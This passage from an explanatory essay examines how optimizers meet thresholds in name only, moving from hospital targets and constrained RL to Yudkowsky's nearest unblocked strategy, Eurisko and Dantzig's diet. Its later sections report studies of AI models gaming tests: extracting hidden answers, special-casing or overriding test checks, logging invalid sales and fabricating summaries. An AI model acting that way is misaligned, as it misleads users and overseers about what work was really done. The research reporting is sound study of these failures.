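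The economists' two comparisons suggest that the shorter waits saved these lives, rather than the extra admissions. Across 36 diagnosis groups, the target cut waits more for severe conditions but didn't raise admissions more for them, and deaths fell most in the severe groups. When the wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions but cut waits by about as much as usual, and its effect on deaths did not vary significantly with crowding.

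Deaths fell for strokes, respiratory diseases and other conditions that need fast treatment, but not significantly for cancers, where an hour more or less in the emergency department should make little difference. Nearly half of the time saved came from starting treatment sooner, and most of the rest came from shorter treatment in the emergency department, which got admitted patients to specialists earlier.

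#### Weak points in the estimate

The mortality estimate assumes that, among patients who would have waited equally long without the limit, those who left before it were similar to those who stayed past it. Gruber and colleagues found no detectable difference between the two groups in age or arrival by ambulance. The patients who left in time had slightly worse medical histories, which would tend to make the estimated benefit too small.

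A bigger worry is that the rule gives staff no further reason to hurry once a patient has passed four hours, because the hospital pays the same fine whether the patient leaves after five hours or ten. These patients are in the same position as the pupil with a score of 22. Gruber and colleagues assume that the target did not change outcomes for patients who stayed more than about 20 minutes past the limit. They use those patients' death rate to estimate what would have happened without the target to the patients who left earlier. If staff neglected patients who had passed the limit, that death rate would be too high, and so would the estimate of lives saved.

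Long waits are dangerous enough for this to matter. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports on a study of more than 5 million patients treated in England between 2016 and 2018. There was one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arrival. This is a correlation, and patients who wait that long may differ in other ways, but it is consistent with the evidence that waiting itself causes deaths.

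Gruber and colleagues found that the target shifted some waiting from one patient to another. When many patients were close to four hours, new arrivals with predicted waits of three to four hours waited longer, because doctors turned to those about to breach the limit. They found no such jump at the four-hour mark for new arrivals with predicted waits under three hours.

### Agents trained under a cost limit

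Engineers can write a threshold directly into the training of an AI agent. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually changes its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to earn more. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which records damage or danger. The problem is to

maximize J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where π is the policy, J_R(π) is the total reward it earns on average, J_C(π) is its average total cost, and d is the limit. A welfare floor has the same form, with the shortfall in welfare as the cost.

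A common training method uses the Lagrangian

L = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The agent changes its policy to increase L. Meanwhile, the training program raises the penalty λ when cost is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, when cost is below the limit.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, which earns 10 points and breaks 4 parcels, or a slow route, which earns 6 points and breaks none. The limit is an average of 1 broken parcel per trip. The best policy takes the fast route on a quarter of trips. It earns an average of 7 points per trip and breaks an average of 1 parcel, the most the limit allows. The penalty settles at 1 point per broken parcel, which makes the two routes equally attractive.

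Training doesn't have to approach this policy smoothly. Suppose the penalty starts at 0 and changes by a tenth of the difference between cost and limit after each round, while the robot always takes whichever route looks better at the current penalty. It takes the fast route for the first four rounds, breaking four times the permitted number of parcels in each, until the penalty reaches 1.2. Then it takes the slow route until the penalty falls enough for the fast route to look better again. After that, it takes the fast route in one round out of four. It breaks either 4 parcels or none in each round, and its long-run average is exactly at the limit.

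The same method can therefore overshoot the limit, settle at it or stay below it, depending on when training stops and whether engineers average over rounds. Smaller policy changes would reduce the swings. If the robot may break at most 1 parcel on every trip, it has to take the slow route every time, and its reward falls from 7 to 6.

Engineers can also build in a margin by training with a stricter limit. With a limit of 0.8, the robot takes the fast route on a fifth of trips. If parcels then break 25 percent more often than they did in training, the robot breaks an average of 1 per trip, which is the original limit. A robot trained at the original limit would break 1.25. The cautious robot's safety depends on how accurately the engineers estimated the error.

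#### Several reward models at once

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, often scoring each response with a reward model, a network fitted to people's ratings. With several reward models, a developer can maximize helpfulness while requiring other qualities, such as harmlessness and truthfulness, to meet minimum average scores over all prompts. The training method is the same as for the robot, with a separate penalty for each minimum.

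A model can meet a floor on average truthfulness and still give many bad responses. Suppose the floor is 5, and half the prompts are easy and half are hard. A model that scores 9 on the easy prompts and 1 on the hard ones passes. If improving easy answers sacrifices less helpfulness than improving hard ones, training will push the model toward this pattern. The hard prompts are then neglected like the pupils far below the pass mark, though here it happens because the target is an average rather than a count.

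Setting separate floors for different kinds of prompts would prevent this if the developer knows which kinds to separate. Wojtowicz and colleagues set a separate floor for each annotator, which worked similarly, but their experiment did not train a language model by reinforcement learning.

The robot and the two kinds of prompts are worked examples of what the training method is designed to produce. A real agent may fall short because it explores too little, its cost estimates are noisy, or its network can't represent the best policy. The examples can't show how often that happens, so they are weaker evidence about trained agents than the hospital data is about doctors.

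### Why the hospital target did more good

The four-hour target and the school pass marks both changed how people spent their effort, but they differed in who benefited. This is probably partly because hospitals could meet the limit for almost every patient, so staff had less reason to give up on anyone. A teacher in Texas thought it would take two years to get one pupil to pass, whereas the patients affected by the hospital target needed to leave an hour earlier on average.

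The hospital limit also sped up care most for the patients who most needed it, because the severely ill were the most likely to exceed the limit. In a school, by contrast, the pupils who most need help are furthest from the pass mark, so helping them does least to raise the number who pass.

Cutting waits was also useful in itself. The placeholder admissions show that doctors sometimes stopped the clock without providing much extra care, but the easiest way to meet the target still often involved seeing patients sooner. If it had been easier to move everyone into a corridor relabelled as a ward, the same limit might not have saved any lives.

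Gruber and colleagues suggest two reasons why hospitals hadn't cut waits on their own. Doctors may not fully act in their patients' interests, or they may not know how much patients would gain from faster treatment. The researchers can't separate these explanations with their data. Emergency doctors often can't tell at first which patients have a time-sensitive condition, so a rule that speeds up treatment for everyone also speeds it up for patients whose urgency nobody has noticed.

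If the problem was ignorance, a better-informed AI whose objective was to keep patients alive would treat the urgent ones quickly anyway, so the limit would not change its behavior. But if the problem was motivation, an AI with some other objective would still need the limit, and its better information would give it more ways around the limit.

### From institutions to stronger optimizers

Schools and hospitals are good evidence of the direction in which thresholds change behavior. Their staff responded to thresholds even though they had limited information and professional reasons to care about everyone in their charge. A system that searches more plans and has no such reasons should respond at least as strongly.

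English emergency departments are a poor guide to how strong the response to a threshold could get. A typical department had about 3.5 doctors on shift and only three or four patients approaching the waiting-time limit at any one time, so staff rarely had much choice about whom to rush. Many hospitals also paid fines that they could have avoided by falsifying a few more records. Most staff didn't do this, perhaps out of honesty or fear of getting caught.

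Better prediction would remove some of these limits. An AI that ran the department to minimize cost, and could predict each patient's course when they arrived, would know whom it could safely keep waiting until just before the deadline. It would also know which patients would miss the deadline whatever it did, and once it had incurred the fine for them, the four-hour rule would give it no reason to treat them quickly.

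## The nearest unblocked strategy and floors met in name only

When English hospitals admitted patients mainly to stop the four-hour clock, they met the target without giving those patients much extra care. The caretaker with 100 units hasn't done anything like this yet, because its designers measured every good correctly and it could only bring friendship up to 10 by providing 10 units of it. In the real world, there are usually several ways to bring a score up to 10, and some involve no friendship and are harder to rule out than they seem.

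### An AI told to produce happiness

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an Arbital article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes the problem in general terms. Suppose an AI ranks plan X highest, and its programmers add a penalty that they think rules out X and everything like it. The AI may then choose the plan most similar to X that doesn't trigger the penalty.

In Yudkowsky's example, programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness, defined in terms of the states of people's brains. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The pleased programmers add computing power, and the AI starts planning to give people heroin. They notice in time and subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin. Once it gets slightly smarter, it plans to use cocaine instead. They penalize every drug on the current list of prohibited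 drugs, and it looks into inventing a new drug.

The programmers find a way to penalize the AI for forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone. The AI then plans to build a separate machine to administer the heroin. When they penalize that, it plans to pay humans to do it. When they penalize all involuntary drugging, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin. They penalize persuasion too, and the AI goes back to taking out the garbage.

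All seems well until the AI is too intelligent for anyone to edit it against its will. It then thinks of a strategy that none of the penalties covers, which is to alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates and look after their twitching bodies so that they stay happy.

Yudkowsky also sets out the sequence in symbols:

1. In round i, the AI has a utility function Uᵢ, and the best plan it can find is Xᵢ, which the programmers see is bad.
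2. They devise a penalty Pᵢ to exclude the bad part of Xᵢ and add it to the utility function, so that Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ. The penalty is zero for most plans and negative for the ones it catches.
3. The best plan the AI can find is now Xᵢ*, which seems acceptable.
4. The AI becomes able to think of more plans. Under Uᵢ₊₁ the best one is Xᵢ₊₁, which differs from Xᵢ just enough to escape the penalty.
5. The programmers need another penalty, Pᵢ₊₁.

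The programmers get the wrong impression at the third step. Taking out the garbage is only the best plan the AI has thought of so far, so its good behavior is weak evidence that the penalty covers everything they intended.

The story is a thought experiment that assumes favorable conditions for the programmers. They can read the AI's plans before it acts, it doesn't deceive them, and it lets them edit its goal until the last round. Whether such a series of patches must go on forever is a separate question.

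### Why the replacement resembles the original

When one plan is excluded, the AI picks the highest-scoring plan that remains, whether or not it resembles the excluded one. Suppose heroin would produce 100 points of happiness, cocaine 95 and taking out the garbage 5. A penalty of 100 brings heroin down to zero, so the AI picks cocaine. If it had known of an unrelated plan worth 97, it would have picked that.

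Cocaine scores almost as well as heroin because it also produces intense pleasure by acting directly on the brain. Whatever made the first plan score well tends to make similar plans score well too, and penalizing the first plan doesn't change that. So "nearest" describes what the search usually finds, not what the AI is trying to do.

The resemblance may not be obvious to a person. Rewiring a brain looks nothing like injecting heroin, but both flood the brain with opiates, which is what the utility function rewards. Programmers who check only for other drugs and other ways of giving them would miss the rewiring.

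A fixed penalty can also be too small. If heroin were worth 250 points, it would still be worth 150 after the penalty, and the AI would go ahead with it. A floor doesn't have this weakness, but it only excludes plans that fall short of the requirement as written, so an optimizer can get around it the same way the AI got around the ban on heroin.

### Three preconditions

Yudkowsky expects the problem when a system searches for plans by their consequences, when the domain is rich, and when the designers can't specify exactly what they value.

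A consequentialist system chooses actions for their consequences. If something blocks a plan that leads to its goal, the same search may find a similar plan that also leads there. A washing machine, by contrast, runs a fixed program, so if somebody disables the spin cycle, it won't find another way to dry the clothes. The caretaker is consequentialist by construction. An AI can also be partly consequentialist, for example if it searches for solutions to a coding problem but responds to small talk without searching.

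A domain is rich if nobody can be sure of having described all the relevant alternatives to a plan. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich, because a player who wants to avoid the center square can check the other eight and confirm that none of them is strategically almost the same. Producing pleasure is a rich domain, because nobody can check every chemical and trick that might do it. The caretaker's world has so far been about as simple as tic-tac-toe, with six goods and one way to produce each, so the caretaker had nothing to discover beyond the exact minimum.

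Chess shows why it matters that designers know their own values. Human players can't always find the winning moves, but they can say exactly which final positions count as a win, and a program with that definition needs no list of forbidden moves. By contrast, Yudkowsky imagines an early program that, for some strange reason, keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board. If its programmers forbid this, it may well start throwing the queen onto the left edge, because the original reason is still there.

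Human welfare has no short, exact definition like that of checkmate. Even "poisonous", which seems simple, covers an enormously complicated set of molecules. If designers could give an AI everything that people mean by "low-value", a single instruction to produce happiness but not in low-value ways would exclude every bad plan. Yudkowsky thinks the concept is too complicated to convey with a few patches or a set of examples that people have labeled as bad.

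This argument gives a reason to expect harmful workarounds, but it doesn't prove that every ban has one. A particular bad plan may have no close substitutes, or only ones that take more resources. As evidence from human behavior, Yudkowsky says that businesses often respond to a new law by doing just enough to comply, but he doesn't name any cases.

### Would anyone build such a system?

In a comment on the article, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that people probably won't build systems that maximize one thing and use an improvised penalty to exclude some bad solutions, because the approach "looks totally doomed". He argued that designers who want something they can't define explicitly have to build a system that doesn't maximize an explicit definition. He expected reasonable researchers to spend their time on workable designs, or on designs that fail for subtle reasons.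 He said he wasn't sure he disagreed with Yudkowsky, since they both thought such a system would fail.

Yudkowsky replied that he and Christiano might disagree about whether advanced AIs will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". Christiano was interested in approval-directed agents, which choose the actions that a human overseer would approve of instead of pursuing a goal of their own. Yudkowsky bet that such an agent, once designed in detail, would turn out to maximize something. He offered to clarify in the article that the problem comes from consequentialism or maximization in a rich domain where nobody can write down human values precisely.

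An optimizer with welfare floors is close to the kind of system that Christiano thought nobody would build. However, engineers do train agents under cost limits, and they can train language models to meet minimum scores in the same way. Christiano could reply that a language model's scores come from reward models, not from an explicit definition. A reward model helps if it has learned what people care about, but an optimizer can still search for responses that the reward model overrates.

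Language models have since made a stronger version of the objection possible. A model trained on human writing can tell that a ban on heroin isn't permission to use cocaine. It can use words such as "poisonous" correctly without being given a definition. Perhaps designers can say that people must have real friends and rely on the model to understand what they mean.

This objection weakens the precondition about specifying values, because the model may already have a good idea of what a friend is. But a model that understands a rule's purpose might not act on it, just as a tax lawyer who designs a loophole may understand the law's purpose better than anybody. The objection works only if the model's search aims at what the designers meant, which depends on how they trained it as well as on what it knows.

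### Scores without the good

An optimizer that stops at the bare minimum still provides 10 real units of friendship. It could do worse by producing a friendship score of 10 without any friendship. It would then meet the floor in name only, because the score would no longer measure friendship.

Each of the caretaker's four protected goods could come apart from its score in this way:

| Good | Measured criterion | A cheap way to meet the floor |
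|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Score on a yearly test | Drill people in the answers the night before and let them forget afterwards |
| Friendship | Minutes a week spent talking with a friend | Pair people up as "friends" and have them read scripted calls to each other |
| Autonomy | Number of decisions a person makes each day | Let people choose among forty breakfast cereals while the AI picks their job and home |
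| Health | Blood pressure and temperature at a checkup | Give people drugs that bring the readings into the normal range that day |

An auditor who checked every number in these schemes would find them all accurate, because people do answer the questions correctly and make forty choices. Those people would still know little and have no say in anything important.

#### Ten units of friendship for the price of one

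Suppose the caretaker finds that scripted calls can produce a friendship score of 10 for 1 unit of resources instead of 10. It still spends 30 units on knowledge, autonomy and health, which leaves 69 units for pleasure instead of 60.

The table compares this plan with the honest plan and with what the caretaker would do without a floor on friendship. Every plan includes 10 units each of knowledge, autonomy and health, and no play.

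| Plan | Pleasure | Friendship score | Real friendship | Meets the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spending on friendship | 70 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Scripted calls | 69 | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| Real friendship | 60 | 10 | 10 | Yes |

The scripted calls are the nearest unblocked strategy. The floor rules out the caretaker's preferred plan, which has 70 units of pleasure and no friendship, so the caretaker chooses a plan that is almost the same. The floor's only effect is that 1 unit of resources goes to calls that nobody enjoys.

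Raising the floor no longer helps. If a scripted point of friendship always takes a tenth of a unit, moving the floor from 10 to 20 adds 10 points of scripted calls and lowers pleasure from 69 to 68, while real friendship stays at zero. The shadow price has fallen from 1 to 0.1. Designers who don't know about the calls might take this as good news, since protecting friendship now seems to require giving up only a tenth as much pleasure.

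The caretaker would choose the fake even if it used only slightly fewer units than the real thing. If the calls used 9.9 units instead of 1, the caretaker would still choose them because pleasure would rise from 60 to 60.1, even though people would lose all 10 units of friendship.

Some real friendship remains if the fake kind takes more resources or is limited in supply. Suppose people will put up with only enough scripted calls to earn 6 points, again at a tenth of a unit each. The caretaker uses 0.6 units to earn all 6 points and provides 4 units of real friendship to make up the rest. Pleasure comes to 65.4. People still get much less real friendship than the intended minimum of 10 units.

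So whether a floor protects anyone depends on the easiest way to raise the score, as it did in the English hospitals. If the caretaker could fake all four goods using 1 unit each, it would put 96 units into pleasure and provide none of the goods its designers tried to protect.

### Warships as fuel tenders

Something similar happened in 1981, when the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used Eurisko, a program he had written, to design a fleet for a national wargame tournament. Eurisko used rules of thumb to search for useful new ideas and could invent more rules of its own. The game was Traveller's Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player had a trillion credits to spend on futuristic warships. Neither Lenat nor anyone else connected with the program had ever played it.

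The rules set a floor on support ships by requiring each fleet to keep a minimum share of its tonnage away from the battle, in ships serving as fuel tenders. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, explains that one of Eurisko's rules of thumb was to try using one thing for two parts of a design. This suggested using warships as the tenders. Moderately damaged ships at the front then traded places with the fresh warships behind them.

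The rules explicitly permitted the exchange, but players had used it only in desperation near the end of a stalemate, when they had little left except tenders. With warships as tenders, the fleet met the tonnage requirement and also had a reserve of fighting ships. The organizers disliked the result and changed the rules for 1982 so that ships couldn't trade places so quickly. According to Lenat, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One allowed a damaged ship to sink itself so that it wouldn't lower the fleet's overall agility.

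Lenat's *EURISKO*, a companion paper from the same year, describes other designs that exploited exact thresholds. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship.

Eurisko's fleet won in 1981, and a very different fleet won under the new rules in 1982. Most other players in 1981 brought about 20 huge ships, the kind of fleet the game's designers had concluded was best from their own computer analysis. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored with many small weapons. The designers' analysis had missed this design. Each ship had about 50 features to choose, and a fleet could include up to 100 different ships, so there were far too many possibilities to check.

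Lenat looked through Eurisko's results about every 12 hours of running time, weeded out bad rules and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the victory and the program 40 percent, though he wrote that the program had come up with all the innovative designs.

The warships also differ from the scripted calls in that the fleet may have had all the refueling capacity the rules called for. Lenat doesn't suggest that the warships were unable to refuel other ships. The fleet avoided the sacrifice of fighting strength that normally came with providing that capacity.

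Lenat thought that Eurisko's lack of common sense helped, because it had few preconceptions about what a good fleet looked like. It had no information about what fuel tenders are for in a real navy. A modern language model has that information, so ignorance is a less likely explanation if it finds the same kind of loophole.

### Language models that pass without doing the task

A test is also a threshold, since a program either passes or fails it. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI models can do, reported that it couldn't get a reliable result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so much.

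METR had been trying to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR does this by giving a model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate work that included code to reveal the hidden tests.

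METR normally counts these attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gives over 270 hours. METR considers none of these numbers robust. It also doesn't believe that the model is far ahead of its rivals, so the highest figure probably reflects cheating more than skill. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but it has also acknowledged the behavior in its system card for GPT-5.6, which R&D World quotes as describing "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

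#### A sales quota met with invalid sales

An experiment on sales quotas comes closer to a welfare floor. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models on eight tasks where they can score well by doing something unintended. In one, the model has to record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter, but the valid sales fall short of its quota. Its emails include ways to make up the difference, such as claiming another person's sale or approving too large a discount. Models often reached the quota, and this was among the three tasks with the highest average rates of gaming.

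In another task, the model has to summarize several articles, but one of the files is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the program that would check its work, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary of the missing article. Even so, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 gamed their tasks the least of the models tested, and Grok 4 did so the most.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on problems such as math and coding, where a program can check the answers. Rates of gaming rose by 32 to 170 percent after the training. Letting models reason longer before answering raised the rates slightly on average, but lowered them on some tasks. The increase after training is roughly what we'd expect from the argument about consequentialist search, since the training rewards a model for finding whatever scores well. But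 the experiment can't show which part of the training caused the increase.

#### Tests that no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) detects programs that pass tests in name only. It takes existing coding problems and changes their tests to contradict the written specification. For example, a test might require a function that checks for prime numbers to report that 7 isn't prime. A model that follows the specification must fail, so every pass shows that the model violated the specification.

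GPT-5 passed 76 percent of a set of impossible problems drawn from realistic projects with many files, but only 2.9 percent of a comparable set of small, self-contained ones. The projects gave models more to exploit, although the two sets also differed in other ways, including the models' tools.

The instructions told models not to change the tests. Some models changed them anyway, but others found ways to comply with this rule and still pass:

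- They wrote objects that count as equal to anything a test compares them with.
- They kept track of how often a test had called a function and changed the answer accordingly.
- They checked for the exact input used in the test and returned the answer it expected.

These methods closely resemble editing the test, but a ban on editing doesn't rule out any of them. Zhong and colleagues also tried making the test files read-only. This worked well against models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it didn't stop the other methods.

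#### Hidden measures of the real goal

A program can also pass its tests without any deliberate trick. *SpecBench* (2026) includes 30 large programming tasks, from a simple parser to an entire operating system kernel, and separates the tests a model can see from hidden ones that combine the same features the way a user would. All the leading models passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. Part of this gap may come from honest mistakes that the visible tests didn't catch. The cause makes little difference to someone who relies on the software, just as a person without friends is no better off if the caretaker made an honest error.

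*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to small text-based worlds. Each world has a reward that the model can observe, like the friendship score, and a hidden one that also reflects safety, like real friendship. Without any training on these worlds, leading models scored highly on the observed reward but failed on the hidden one. Reinforcement learning didn't fix the problem in smaller models, because they settled on a rewarding strategy before finding the safe one.

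### When models keep to the intent

Models often respect the purpose of a rule, particularly when someone explains it. Under the strictest instructions in *ImpossibleBench*, a model that found a flawed test was to stop and explain the flaw, and not change its code just to pass the test. In one set of small problems, GPT-5 violated the specification 92 percent of the time under looser instructions and 1 percent under the strictest ones. For o3, an older OpenAI model, the rate fell from over 85 percent to 33 percent.

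Some of the violations under looser instructions may have been misunderstandings. The loosest version told models both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) uses similar tasks, such as checking for palindromes. The specification says to ignore case and punctuation, but one test requires rejecting "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The model also learns that the task counts as accepted only when all tests pass. A programmer with those instructions might reasonably wonder whether the customer cared more about the specification or the tests.

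Clear instructions helped much less on realistic projects, where Zhong and colleagues found that moving from loose to strict instructions cut GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 percent. Letting the model flag the problem and stop cut the rate further, to 9 percent, but the same option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

In the sales task, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues brought gaming close to zero by telling models not to log invalid sales. But they knew which exploit to forbid, and they point out that developers usually won't know every exploit in advance. Similarly, the caretaker's designers can forbid scripted phone calls only if they have thought of them.

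Results for newer models are mixed. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested several models on 20 coding tasks, with three runs per task. It concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the cheating that users had reported in earlier ones. Across models, though, attempts to cheat tended to be more common on harder tasks. This fits the caretaker example, in which faking becomes worthwhile when the real thing is harder to deliver.

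*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers the broadest comparison, with tasks from ten categories, including math, writing, coding and board games. In most tasks, the model finds a clue that leads to an answer it isn't supposed to use. For example, a model asked to work out where a photograph was taken may come across a file with the coordinates. Noticing the file is fine, but trying to read it counts as cheating.

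Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7. Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero in five of the ten categories, including software engineering, but it cheated 62 percent of the time in mathematical research. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that a model didn't take the opportunities they planted.

These tasks are a better guide to the caretaker's floors than the impossible ones, such as an unreachable quota or a contradictory test, which a model cannot pass honestly. The caretaker can provide real friendship, but gets less pleasure if it does. *CheatBench* makes honest success look possible but difficult, and usually leaves the rule against cheating implicit, as people do in ordinary life. Adding "Don't cheat!" or an instruction to work independently could reduce cheating substantially, but not reliably. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for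 example, cheated more when told to submit its own work.

A model that understands a rule's intent may still break it. In one run, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After seven designs had failed, it searched for a colleague's submission and found it. In its recorded reasoning, it correctly noted that using the colleague's work would misrepresent its own abilities and concluded that it shouldn't look. Its next command opened the file. This is a single striking case, which Phan and colleagues chose as an illustration.

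## Repairing constraints one at a time

In the early 1950s, George Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight. Dantzig, who had invented the simplex method, decided to let a computer plan his meals. He wanted to feel as full as possible on fewer than 1,500 calories a day, whereas the aim in Stigler's diet problem had been to save money. He measured fullness by the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. He entered data on more than 500 foods into the IBM 701 at the RAND Corporation, where he worked. A colleague, Ray Fulkerson, asked if he was crazy, since people solved such models to make schedules for others to follow.

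The first menu was a bit weird but conceivable, except for 500 gallons of vinegar. The data source listed vinegar as a weak acid containing no water, so all of its weight counted toward fullness. Dantzig decided that vinegar wasn't a food and removed it.

The next day's menu called for 200 bouillon cubes. Dantzig mixed four of them into a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit it out because it was pure brine. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor said that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig then capped bouillon at three cubes a day. By his account, this is how upper bounds on variables entered linear programming.

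Then the computer prescribed two pounds of bran a day. His wife, Anne, doubted that he would make it to the hospital if he ate that much, and she limited him to a couple of cupfuls. With bran capped, the next menu was almost the same, but it had two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead.

At that point Anne ended the experiment. She had been studying the menus and thought they contained some good ideas, so she put him on a diet of her own, and he lost 22 pounds.

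Vinegar was chosen because a number in its data entry was wrong. Removing vinegar did not prevent another food with the same mistake in its entry from turning up next, as any of them could have. Bouillon was chosen because there was no limit on salt, and correcting every number in the data would not have fixed that. After bran was ruled out, molasses was the nearest unblocked strategy because it apparently had much the same nutritional content.

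### Optimize, inspect, exclude, repeat

Dantzig and Anne went through the same cycle as the programmers in Yudkowsky's story about heroin, but with constraints instead of penalties. The computer found the highest-scoring plan and they inspected it. If it was bad, they added a constraint that excluded it and started again. The procedure ends when a plan passes inspection.

If the set of possible plans never changes, the inspectors always judge correctly, and no patch excludes an acceptable plan, then the first plan to pass inspection is the best acceptable plan. This is because the patches have removed every plan that scores higher, and all of those were unacceptable.

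If the number of plans is finite, the procedure also has to end. In the worst case, each patch removes only one plan, and the designers need a patch for every bad plan that scores higher than the best acceptable one. There may be billions of such plans, so it matters how many each patch removes.

### How a few cuts can be enough

Cutting-plane methods are mathematical procedures of this kind that finish quickly. They rely on the acceptable plans forming a convex set, which means that any mixture of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. A straight cut can then separate any bad plan from all the acceptable ones, removing the bad plan and everything else on its side of the cut.

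Suppose a diet contains b bouillon cubes, with 2 grams of salt each, and s spoonfuls of soy sauce, with 1 gram each. Dantzig's patch, b ≤ 3, still permits 200 spoonfuls of soy sauce. The patch 2b + s ≤ 6 also permits three cubes, but it excludes every combination with more than 6 grams of salt. With 500 foods, a single limit on total salt would replace a separate cap on each salty food.

Cuts can shrink the space of plans quickly. If the designers always test the plan at the center of gravity of the remaining space, each cut removes at least 1/e of it, or about 37 percent, however many dimensions the space has. After 20 cuts, at most about one ten-thousandth of the space remains.

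An optimizer proposes the plan with the highest score, which usually lies at the edge of the space of plans, so a cut may remove only a thin slice. With well-chosen cuts, the optimizer's plans still get arbitrarily close to the best acceptable one, but this can take many more rounds.

A different guarantee applies to reward functions, which score an AI agent's behavior. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) studies a method that corrects a faulty reward function using people's preferences between pairs of behaviors. It proves that once another repair no longer changes the agent's best policy, that policy performs at least as well as a reference policy chosen beforehand. The proof assumes, among other things, that the repaired function agrees with every recorded preference. If the reference policy is poor, the agent's policy could be poor too and still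 meet the guarantee.

### What breaks the guarantee

Cutting-plane methods assume a fixed space of plans. Dantzig's list of foods was fixed, so he would have run out of foods to cap after about 500. But when an AI invents a drug or a device, it adds a dimension that the existing cuts don't constrain. Similarly, a limit on the salt in 500 known foods doesn't restrict the 501st until somebody enters its salt content.

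Acceptable plans may also not form a convex set. Suppose either of two medicines is safe alone, but half a dose of each is dangerous. Any linear constraint that rules out the mixture also rules out at least one of the safe plans, so designers must either accept that loss or use a patch that removes only a small region around the mixture.

Small patches become impractical when plans have many dimensions. Suppose a plan consists of ten numbers, and each patch covers a tenth of the range of each number. Each patch then covers one ten-billionth of the space, so covering it all takes at least ten billion patches. The designers only need to cover the bad plans that score higher than the best acceptable one, but even if those make up just a millionth of the space, they need at least 10,000 patches. By contrast, 51 cuts through the center of gravity would shrink the whole space to less than a ten-billionth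 of its original size.

The procedure also assumes that people can inspect a plan before it hurts anyone. Dantzig could read each menu before supper, and the worst he suffered was a mouthful of brine. If the caretaker with 100 units paired children with scripted friends, the damage might take years to show, and a patch added then would be too late for those children.

Finally, people have to recognize every bad plan. Suppose inspectors miss only 1 percent of bad plans, their mistakes are independent, and the optimizer proposes 200 bad plans before it reaches an acceptable one. The chance that the inspectors catch all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. Otherwise they approve a bad plan and stop, believing the repairs have worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of the same outcome when AI agents do safety research. The agents' results could look compelling but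 contain undetected critical errors, leaving people wrongly confident that a system is safe.

### Patch-resistant problems

AI safety researchers call a problem patch-resistant if they think most simple fixes will fail and make the same difficulty reappear somewhere else. This judgment depends on what people currently know, so a patch-resistant problem may still have a solution.

The nearest unblocked strategy problem may be patch-resistant. On this view, an AI whose goals covered everything people care about would rarely look for harmful workarounds, but nobody yet knows how to build one, and banning more individual drugs would probably achieve little.

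Artificial intelligence researchers have faced such problems before. Early reasoning programs used rules such as "if the sprinkler was on, the grass is wet" and "if the grass is wet, it probably rained". Chaining these rules wrongly implies that a running sprinkler is evidence of rain. Researchers tried adding exceptions and using more elaborate logics. Bayesian networks, which represent causes and their probabilities, handled such cases in a general way. In these networks, learning that the sprinkler was on automatically makes rain a less likely explanation for the wet grass.

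Protecting human welfare may be harder than solving the sprinkler problem, which had a compact solution, because if Yudkowsky is right, there is no compact description of what people value.

A problem described as patch-resistant may still have a simple fix. Dantzig's switch from bran to molasses is an example of patch resistance, but a single limit on salt might have permanently solved the bouillon problem.

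### Learning the rule behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested having the AI work out the general rule that its patches have in common. He imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owners tell it not to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one. They forbid that too, and then red vases, mauve-turquoise vases and black vases with cloisonné enamel. A robot that asked what its owners were trying to prevent with all these patches might conclude that it shouldn't break vases at all.

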